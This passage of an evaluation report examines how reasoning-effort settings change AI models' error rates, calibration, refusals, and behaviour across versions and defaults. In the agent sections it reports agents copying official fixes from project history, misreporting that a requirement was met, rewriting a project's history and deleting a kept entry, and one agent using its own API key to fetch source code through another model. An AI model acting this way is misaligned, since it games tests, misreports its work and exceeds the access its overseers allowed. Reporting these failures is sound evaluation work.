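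FutureSearch suggests that agents at high effort second-guess good findings and pursue sources of little value. This is plausible, but scores, costs and running times cannot confirm it. The company later estimated that GPT-5 took 230 seconds per task at low effort and 217 at high effort, so it may not have done more research at high effort.

Extra reasoning did little to improve numerical estimates either. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and required an estimate and a 95% interval for each. Across nine reasoning models, error size showed no significant trend with effort. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2, whose median error fell from 70.6% of the true value at low effort to 39.0% at medium.

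Unanswered questions distort some of these comparisons.

| Model | No valid answer, low effort | No valid answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner looks four times as accurate at low effort, but it answered only about 45 of the 400 questions because Hobor and colleagues capped its reasoning at 2,000 tokens, and it usually used them all before writing an answer. The questions it did answer were probably easier than average. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing errors only on questions that a model answered at both settings and reporting the share of missing answers separately.

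Some apparent effects of reasoning effort in a study of grading disappear when one checks how much the models reasoned. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) had five models judge 900 conversations in which high school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Three people had judged the same conversations, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. The table gives each model's agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The brackets show the average number of reasoning tokens in a sample of 20 conversations.

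| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 (0) | 0.700 (70) | 0.743 (119) | 0.742 (181) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 (0) | 0.705 (40) | 0.752 (108) | 0.763 (194) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 (0) | 0.760 (42) | 0.759 (96) | 0.763 (188) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 (0) | 0.710 (0) | 0.782 (716) | 0.771 (417) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not available | 0.794 (100) | 0.788 (120) | 0.793 (124) |

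Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement hardly changed, but neither did the amount it reasoned, so we can learn little from the result about whether reasoning helps it to grade. Gemini 3 Flash did not reason at all at low effort, and it reasoned more at medium than at high. Its agreement rose when it started to reason.

The two smaller GPT models did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Across all the models, agreement rose significantly with effort, but no single step from one level to the next was significant, so the dips might be due to chance. Agreement also had limited room to improve, because the human graders' agreement with each other, on a similar scale, ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 depending on what they were judging.

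### Tasks solved only at lower effort

A slow mode can score higher overall and still fail tasks that the fast mode solved. On Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues found at least one such task for each of the eight models they tested. They also examined the records of DeepSWE, the set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. From high to extra-high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 to 85. From their lowest to their highest effort levels, four of the five models in these records lost two to 11 tasks. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost none, but it had solved only five at low effort.

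Sun and colleagues caution that reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each run, whatever the effort level, at least one of four runs will succeed 76% of the time. With four runs at each level, the model will therefore solve the task at low effort and fail it at high effort 18% of the time by luck alone.

An evaluator can measure the chance rate by running the fast mode eight times on each task and splitting the runs into two groups of four. Some tasks will have a success in the first group and none in the second, even though the model hasn't changed. If switching to high effort loses no more tasks than this, there is no evidence that extra reasoning made any task harder. When reversals occur at the chance rate, a developer can get much of the benefit of switching settings by trying again in the same setting.

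### Rising, flat and falling curves

Accumulation models assume that more time brings more evidence, and the simplest ones also assume that the evidence tends to favour the correct answer. A speed-accuracy curve that rises and then levels off, as on the symbolic tasks, fits these assumptions. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the AI model may already be doing as well as it can, or the extra text may only repeat what it had worked out. It is also possible that the setting didn't change the amount of reasoning, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the grading study, which can be checked by comparing token counts.

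The models can produce even a falling curve if the evidence is misleading on some questions. Suppose the drift rate is 2 on 80% of questions and -0.25 on the other 20%, and the noise is 1. The formula for the error rate then gives these values.

| Threshold | Errors on ordinary questions | Errors on misleading questions | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 56% | 21% |
| 1 | 2% | 62% | 14% |
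| 2 | less than 0.1% | 73% | 15% |
| 4 | less than 0.1% | 88% | 18% |

At first, raising the threshold removes more errors on ordinary questions than it adds on misleading ones. Once the ordinary questions have almost no errors left, the overall error rate starts to rise. An evaluator who measured only the first two thresholds would have predicted further improvement.

A curve can therefore peak below the top setting without any change in how the model reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort, not max, on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. FutureSearch has a different explanation for web research, which is that an agent that second-guesses a good finding discards evidence it already had. Standard accumulation models don't include this step.

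An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by running the same questions repeatedly at several effort levels. If misleading evidence is the cause, the model should give the same wrong answer more often as effort rises. If the model is discarding good findings, the correct answer should appear in its earlier work and then disappear.

### What agents do differently

The effort setting can change an agent's method as well as how much it reasons. In the original version of the software repair test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the existing fix much more often at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues describe one task that it solved both with reasoning off and at extra-high effort. With reasoning off, it worked out a repair from the problem description and the code, which took 15 calls and cost $0.19. At extra-high effort, it did similar work, then found the official fix in the project's history,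 copied it over its own version and submitted it, which took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

On the corrected version of the test, which removed this shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.1% of the 44 tasks at both low and extra-high effort. Each success rate has a 95% interval of about 44% to 72%, so extra-high effort could still have an advantage that the test was too small to detect. The model still tried to find answers online, on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high. Other models did better with more effort even without the shortcut. Between low and max effort, Kimi K3 gained 16 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 18.

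On the corrected tasks, all eight models also checked their work more at the highest effort level than at the lowest. This was true of tasks they passed at both levels and of tasks they failed at both. The increase on failed tasks suggests that the extra checks often did not find what was wrong. The counts are approximate because Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the checks.

Two Terminal-Bench tasks show how a careful run can fail where a quick one passes. In a task about DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the test's check of that requirement. In a task about cleaning up a software project, GLM-5.2 at max effort ran more checks than at its lower setting, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed an entry it was supposed to keep.

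Recording only whether each task succeeded would hide these differences. An evaluator can also count how often an agent checks its work, looks for existing answers or makes changes that nobody asked for. These counts help predict which other tasks a fast mode's results will carry over to. For example, a fast mode that skips checks will probably do worst on tasks where a check would have caught the mistake.

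### Confidence and guessing

A wrong answer does less harm if the model marks it as uncertain. One way to test calibration is to ask the model for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and count how often they do. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this with forecasting questions on quantities such as the size of a silver shortage.

| Model | Ranges containing the true value, low effort | Medium | High |
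|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

All four models were overconfident at every setting. Only Claude Opus 4.5 changed by more than sampling error would easily explain. Its score also improved on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and misses, so giving wider ranges does not alone explain its improvement.

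Hobor and colleagues found much worse overconfidence in their test of population statistics. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Higher effort widened the intervals relative to the estimates but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. The choice of model mattered far more, with Claude Opus 4.5's intervals containing the true value 42.6% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 9.5%.

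This overconfidence was consistent enough to correct. For each combination of model, effort level and data set, Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers to calculate how much to widen the intervals. When they applied the correction to the remaining answers, most combinations came close to the intended 95% coverage. A developer could do the same for a fast mode, with a separate correction for each setting and kind of question.

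Models also differ in how often they guess when they could admit that they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and measures guessing with what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model with little knowledge can have a low rate if it usually declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

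Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, at medium effort. A rate at one setting does not show whether a model guesses more or less often when it reasons more.

The results for Claude Fable 5.2 suggest little change between its top settings. It answered 77% of questions correctly at high effort, 78% at extra high and 79% at max. The firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 64, 65 and 67. The model therefore answered about 12% or 13% of questions wrongly at each setting, which implies a hallucination rate of a little under 60%. These settings are all slow modes, so the figures don't measure how often the model guesses at low effort.

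A fast mode is not always more likely to guess than a slower one. In the estimation study, most invalid answers were refusals to estimate or requests for more information, apart from DeepSeek-Reasoner's blanks. From low to high effort, the share of questions without a valid answer fell from 33.5% to 22.2% for GPT-5-mini but rose from 2.0% to 8.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Missing answers, refusals and harmful answers

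A slow mode can also fail to answer because it reasons for too long. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Haiku 5.5 at max effort reached its output limit on 2.0% of attempts. These failures were spread across 14.7% of the families, so they affected its family pass^4 more than you would expect from a 2.0% rate. GPT-6.2 Astra had no such failures at extra-high effort.

Refusals can distort a comparison of settings too. Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 was 61.1% at low effort and 63.0% at max effort, so the setting appears to make little difference. At max effort, however, the model's safety systems blocked 1.6% of attempts, although the test contains only harmless prompts. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise the max-effort score to 67.4%. If the model refused less often at low effort, the comparison would hide some of the benefit of extra reasoning for the answers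 it did give. Kelly and colleagues break down refusals and missing answers only for the highest-effort runs, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

To assess safety at each setting, an evaluator needs to measure both how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, it usually responded harmlessly to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. But a developer cannot infer from these overall results how the model behaves at low effort. With less reasoning, a model might miss the harmful purpose of a request, or refuse a harmless one because it contains an alarming word.

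Measuring such rare failures takes many more prompts than measuring ordinary errors. Suppose a model helps with 0.5% of harmful requests at high effort and 1% at low effort. By the formula for comparing two error rates, an evaluator would need about 4,700 independent requests at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator who used only a few hundred requests could see no failures in either mode, even if the fast mode were twice as likely to comply.

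## Checking whether the error profile survives new versions and changed defaults

After an evaluator measures the error rate of one version of a model, the developer soon replaces that version but keeps the names of the effort levels. The published error rate stays useful only if "low effort" on the new version behaves much like "low effort" on the old one.

### The same setting on successive versions

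Kelly and colleagues ran 21 models on their test of easy prompts, each at low effort and at a higher setting. The models include six pairs in which one is a newer version of the other.

| Older and newer version | Average reasoning tokens at low effort | Error rate at low effort | Error rate at highest tested effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 65, then 14 | 3.9%, then 5.1% | 3.2%, then 2.2% |
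| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 79, then 15 | 6.0%, then 6.9% | 3.9%, then 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 120, then 125 | 21.8%, then 9.0% | 14.3%, then 6.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,016, then 1,000 | 25.5%, then 18.7% | 22.7%, then 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,000, then 861 | 18.7%, then 17.8% | 16.2%, then 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 126, then 840 | 61.0%, then 41.5% | 35.3%, then 31.3% |

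The newer version made fewer errors at its highest setting in every pair, but the two OpenAI models made slightly more at low effort. GPT-6 Astra lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy at low effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra lost 2.9. The newer model used about a fifth as many reasoning tokens at low effort, which probably explains much of the difference. Changes of about a point in these error rates could be due to chance. On the stricter family pass^4, GPT-6.2 Astra was 9.0 points better than its predecessor at the highest setting and 6.6 points worse at low effort. Only the 9.0-point gain is clearly larger than sampling error.

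Claude Fable used almost the same number of reasoning tokens at low effort in both versions, yet its error rate fell by more than half. Its whole speed-accuracy curve shifted, whereas the two OpenAI models moved to a different operating point.

The fall in errors between the two Flash-Lite models comes partly from how the test was designed. Kelly and colleagues selected the prompts using mistakes made by a group of models that included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so that model's error rate is higher than it would be on a neutral set of prompts.

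Neither of two methods for predicting a new version's error rate at low effort can replace running it at that setting. One is to assume that the old version's rate still holds. That prediction is within about a point for three of the six pairs, but 6.8 to 19.5 points too high for the others. The other method is to measure the new version's error rate at high effort and add the old version's increase from high to low effort. This predicts 2.9% errors for GPT-6.2 Astra, which made 5.1%, and 14.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, which made 9.0%.

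Even when the overall rate holds steady, the errors can move to different tasks. The table gives family pass^4 at low effort.

| Model | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 85.6% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 88.9% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.7% | 67.0% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 67.5% |
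| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 84.3% | 68.7% |

GPT-6.2 Sol scores within about a point of GPT-6.1 Sol overall, but 27.5 points lower on maths and symbols and 24.6 points higher on vision. By a rough calculation, sampling error would account for less than 20 points of either change. A developer who checked only the average would miss both changes, although users who sort lists would now get many more wrong answers and users who send photos would get far fewer.

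### How well token use predicts the loss

An evaluator could spot a risky fast mode from its usage records alone if a model's token count at low effort predicted how much accuracy it loses at that setting. The next table groups the 21 models by provider and orders them by token count.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens at low effort | Error rate at low effort | Accuracy lost against highest tested effort (points) |
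|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 20.7% | 12.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 120 | 21.8% | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 | 10.7% | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 752 | 31.3% | 14.9 |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 11.3% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 | 9.1% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 126 | 61.0% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 | 7.1% | -0.4 |
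| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 | 3.1% | -0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 840 | 41.5% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 861 | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,000 | 18.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,016 | 25.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,219 | 16.7% | 0.3 |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 15 | 6.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65 | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 6.0% | 2.1 |
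| GPT-6.1 Terra | 89 | 8.7% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 307 | 37.0% | 11.8 |

Among the 12 best-scoring models, the rank correlation between token use and loss is about -0.76, where -1 would mean that models that used more tokens always had lower loss. Across all 21 models it is only about -0.19, mainly because the small, cheap models don't fit the pattern.

Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the two Flash-Lite models each lost more than 10 points, although they used between 126 and 840 tokens. In an accumulation model, they may gain less evidence from each token and so need a longer trace to reach the same accuracy. Across all 21 models, a model's error rate at its highest setting is a better guide to its loss, with a rank correlation of about 0.46. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is an exception among the larger models. It used about as many tokens as Gemini 4 Carbon but lost more than twice as much accuracy.

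Token counts from different providers are not directly comparable, because each provider splits text into tokens differently and has its own rules for counting reasoning. Providers also use the label "low" for very different amounts of reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 tokens at extra-high effort, about a quarter of what Gemini 4 Neon used at low effort, and counting differences probably can't explain a gap that large.

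Token counts are more useful for following one model over time. A fall from 79 tokens to 15 is good evidence that the setting has changed. But Claude Fable's results show that a steady count is weak evidence that the error rate has stayed the same.

### The dated contract

Moon argues that people who pay to use a model through its API buy a dated contract, not just access to a named model. The contract covers the model requested, the model that answered, the effort setting or its absence, the token limit, the prompt, the type of service and the price list. Any measurement applies to that contract on that date, and Moon says comparisons between models or effort levels would need to be repeated when the choice of models changes.

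Moon's main experiment, which compared requested and default high effort on Claude Sonnet 5, is weak evidence for this view. Moon found no clear effect apart from the small difference in cost. The model was correct on 139 of 150 attempts when Moon requested high effort and on 137 when Moon left the setting out. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 4.7 points better.

The better evidence comes from Moon, who checked in July 2026 what an omitted setting meant on seven models. Three GPT-5.6 models returned medium as the effort level used. Anthropic's documentation gave high effort as the default for three Claude models, but their reasoning defaults differed. Reasoning was always on for Claude Fable 5, off for Claude Opus 4.8 unless the developer requested it, and left to the model on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no effort setting. An evaluator who omitted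 the setting on all seven would have compared several different modes.

Testing software can also change a request. In Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, choosing "none" for an OpenAI model removes the reasoning setting from the request. GPT-5.5 and later models then appear to reason at their default effort. An evaluator who meant to test a model with reasoning off could therefore publish an error rate measured at the default medium effort as the rate without reasoning.

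### Changed defaults in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had several default reasoning-effort levels in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains the first changes. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

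| Model in Claude Code | Default effort |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, until 4 March | high |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4 March to 7 April | medium |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from 7 April | high |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | extra high |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium |

Anthropic added notices and a more visible control while the default was medium, but most users left the setting alone. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people on the Pro plan could not change the default in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, another of its agents. When Claude Opus 4.7 arrived, Anthropic wrote in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* that anyone who had not chosen a level would move to extra high automatically.

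The complaints in March and April had two other causes. A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. Anthropic had tested that instruction for weeks without finding a problem, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set of tests. The company says its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

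None of the three changes affected the programming interface. An evaluator who measured Claude Opus 4.6 through it would have seen a stable error rate throughout, while people who used the same model in Claude Code got a different one. The two products still differ, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high effort through the programming interface and to medium in Claude Code.

A lower default effort level does not always mean more errors. Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Claude Opus 5 at high effort in the company's tests of coding and office work. It also says that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level.

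Anthropic advises developers to test the levels again after an upgrade, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to keep their current level if the new model supports it. Developers who had switched reasoning off can't do this with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which lack that option, so OpenAI tells them to choose low effort instead. The error rate of their old fast mode is a poor guide to the error rate of its replacement.

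### When the user does not know which mode answered

A provider can also change the error rate by sending requests to a different model or setting. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it and was answering requests for it with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

In Claude Code, short names such as "opus" point to the version Anthropic currently recommends for each cloud service. In late 2026, "opus" meant Claude Opus 5.5 for customers connecting directly to Anthropic and Claude Opus 4.6 for those using Microsoft Foundry.

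Claude Code also switches models when a safety filter flags a request, most often one about cybersecurity or biology. If the filter flags a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 and normally stays on that model for the rest of the session. It usually keeps the same effort level, so Claude Opus 4.8 runs at medium although its own default is high. The switch can happen on the first request, because the files in a project can trigger the filter. Claude Code shows a notice in the main conversation, but an evaluator who ran a set of security tasks without reading these notices could attribute Claude Opus 4.8's errors to Claude Opus 5.5.

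Automatic routers, like the one that chose a model for each ChatGPT prompt when GPT-5 came out, cause a further difficulty because a change in routing can change the overall error rate even if the modes stay the same. These routers try to send harder questions to a slower mode. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. The fast mode gets 2% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones wrong, and the slow mode gets 8% of the hard ones wrong. If the router sends every easy question to the fast mode and every hard one to the slow mode, the overall error rate is 3.2%. If it starts sending half of the hard questions to the fast mode, perhaps because the service is busy, the rate rises to 4.4%.

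An evaluator using a programming interface can often find out which model answered. In Moon's main experiment, every successful response included the model's name. If an app does not show which mode answered, the evaluator can measure only the app's overall error rate on a particular date.

### When to measure again

Repeating a full test every week would be expensive, so an evaluator needs a cheaper way to notice changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a statistical test that should produce few false alarms, miss few real changes and cost little. One method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training.

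That method has two drawbacks here. OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not accept requests for these probabilities when reasoning is on. A tiny change in the probabilities may also have no effect on the error rate. It is simpler to run a small fixed set of questions on a schedule and count the errors, and to log the following with every run:

- the date, the model requested and the model named in the response
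- the effort level sent, or the fact that the request left it out, and any level the response reports back
- the number of reasoning tokens in each answer, including zeros
- the standing instructions, tools, token limit and version of the app
- refusals, answers cut short and notices of a switch to another model

Suppose the fixed set has 200 questions drawn from the model's real work. The evaluator runs it six times to get a baseline, then once a week, always through the product that people use. The fast mode averages 10 errors per run, or 5%. If differences between runs account for about 40% of the variance, as the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort suggest, an unchanged model will usually make between 6 and 14 errors. The following rules fit this example.

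| What the evaluator sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model version, default level, set of levels, standing instruction or tool | Run the full test |
| Average trace length, or the share of answers with a trace, more than a quarter outside the range of the baseline runs | Run the full test |
| At least 7 errors more or fewer than the baseline in one weekly run (3.5 points) | Repeat the run at once, and run the full test if the result is similar |
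| At least 4 errors more or fewer than the baseline on average over four weekly runs (2 points) | Run the full test |

An unchanged model should exceed the weekly limit of 7 errors less than once in five years. If the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, a single run would exceed the limit nearly nine times in ten. If the rate rose to 8%, a single run would exceed it only about four times in ten, but the four-week average would reveal the rise about nine times in ten. A set with a different size or error rate needs different limits, which the evaluator can calculate from the variation between baseline runs.

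The token rule and the error rules catch different changes. The move from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol would have broken the token rule at once, though the overall error rate rose by less than a point. The improvement in Claude Fable would have broken only the error rules. (Both were new versions and would have called for a full test anyway, but a provider can make similar changes without announcing a version.)

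The evaluator should also compare results question by question, because errors can move from one kind of task to another without changing the total. One way is to count the questions that the model got right in all six baseline runs and now gets wrong. A single new failure means little. In Moon's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort solved one problem in only one of five attempts with the same request. To estimate how many such failures to expect by chance, the evaluator can count how often one baseline run failed a question that the other five got right. If new failures are well above that number, or most of them involve one kind of task, the evaluator should run the full test on that kind of task.

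The fixed questions need to stay private. Kelly and colleagues hold back 432 of their 544 prompts so that developers cannot tune models to them. If developers trained a new version on the evaluator's 200 questions, it would make fewer errors on them while its error rate on users' requests stayed the same.

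## Deciding what evaluations should report

Testing a fast mode, and retesting it after each update, takes money that an evaluator could spend on something else. Headline scores often come only from a model's highest effort setting. How much that matters depends on how badly those scores mislead people who use other settings.

### The case for measuring fast modes

Models can rank differently at low effort than at high effort. Kelly and colleagues ranked 18 models by family pass^4 at the highest effort they tested. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, Gemini 4 Neon third and Gemini 4 Hydrogen tenth. At low effort, Neon would rank first, GPT-6.2 Astra third and Hydrogen fourth. Neon's low-effort lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is 12.5 points, more than sampling error would easily explain. But Neon also reasons for much longer there (787 tokens on average, against 14), so GPT-6.2 Astra might still suit someone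 who needs speed. A developer who saw only the highest-effort ranking would not know about this tradeoff.

The size of a model's lead can also change with the effort setting. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) gave agents the same 20 feature requests for a web application, first at each model's default effort and then at its maximum.

| Model | Success at default effort | Success at maximum effort |
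|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 21 points at maximum effort and by three at the default settings. With 20 tasks, the three-point gap is far too small to be meaningful. Most people keep the default, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Even a small difference in error rate can matter to them, because errors add up over a job with many steps.

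### Objections to measuring them

The obvious objection is cost. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each, or 15 to 18 combinations for one model family. Sun and colleagues spent about $7,500 running eight models on four benchmarks at three to five settings each, even though they used only 44 software repair tasks. The whole study, including the analysis of what the agents did, cost about $14,000.

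Adding one fast setting is much cheaper than testing them all. On repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, testing low effort as well as extra-high would cost about a fifth more than testing extra-high alone. Kryukov and colleagues paid about $2,250 for the default runs and $4,100 for the maximum-effort ones. Evaluators can also use the same questions at both settings. Cost is therefore a good reason to skip some settings, but not the highest one or the one most people use.

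A fast mode's error rates vary by task and go out of date when the model changes, but so do scores at the highest setting, which developers publish anyway. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by reporting each kind of task separately, and the second by dating the results and rerunning a small fixed set of questions. Even then, someone whose work resembles none of the tested tasks has to run their own test, and an out-of-date error rate can do harm if readers think it is current.

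The objection from dangerous capabilities is stronger. Tests for these capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, measure the most a model can do. A reassuring result at low effort means little if an attacker can choose a higher setting, so these tests need to be run at high effort. They may need more than one high setting, since the top one does not always score best.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), distinguishes the upper limit of a model's ability from its typical performance. It recommends choosing the effort setting to match the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how often users get false statements or unnecessary refusals should test the mode those users use.

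### What developers and evaluators disclose

How much is disclosed about effort varies between developers, and sometimes between one developer's documents. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives scores at low, medium and high effort. But when OpenAI compared factual errors in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant, it did not give the effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate parts on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and other subjects, so a reader interested in low effort has to look through each one.

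In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic named the effort level at which the model did best on the vending machine test. In the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model matches or exceeds Claude Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. That sentence omits both models' effort levels, and a developer who accepts Opus 5.5's default will run it at medium. The same summary mentions that Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Including an effort level there would be just as useful and take only a few words.

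Outside evaluators tend to label their results more consistently. Kelly and colleagues report the effort level and average reasoning tokens for each of the 52 combinations of model and setting they ran. Artificial Analysis publishes separate scores for Claude Fable 5.2 at high, extra-high and max effort, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page has a section on general testing parameters.

However, knowing the effort level is not enough to reproduce a score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that raised GPT-5.6's scores on a test made of puzzle games. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both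 settings on.

Access to tools and the network can matter as much. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at first solved 37% of the tickets in *Agents on Rails* at maximum effort. Kryukov and colleagues discovered that it had found the API key for its own model and used it to call another model with web search to fetch the application's source code. When they put the key out of reach and locked down the test environment, it solved 17%.

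### What official guidance asks for

The International Network gives the most direct advice: "Evaluators should report reasoning effort settings alongside results". It also recommends recording the model version, the provider and all other settings that affect the output. Evaluators who try several settings should choose between them using questions that don't count towards the published score. Otherwise, if they try five effort levels and report the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. The Network's guide leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

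In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft but objects that it treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a developer can work around a model that always fails the same tasks but not one that fails different tasks each time.

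The Princeton researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They also want evaluators to specify whether a result is good enough for a model that works alone or only for one whose work a person checks. A model with 90% accuracy might be suitable only if a person checks its work. This distinction is useful for fast modes because a person who will check every answer may reasonably prefer faster answers.

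The European Union has a code of practice that helps companies show they comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories recognise that risk assessment should cover "the computing resources available at inference" (while the model is running), as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A higher effort setting uses more of those resources. But the chapter is about large-scale risks, so it gives companies more reason to test what a model can do with a lot of reasoning than how often it makes mistakes with little reasoning.

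An appendix to the same chapter requires companies to show that their evaluations are reproducible and that the results carry over to real conditions. A company probably could not do either without recording the effort level. Companies may choose another way to comply with the Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement. None of this guidance requires companies to publish a fast mode's error rate.

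### Three forms of report

The shortest useful report is a single error rate for the fast mode. It fits next to a headline score, and buyers can use it to compare models. But it applies only to the mix of tasks in the test, and two models with the same rate may fail on different tasks.

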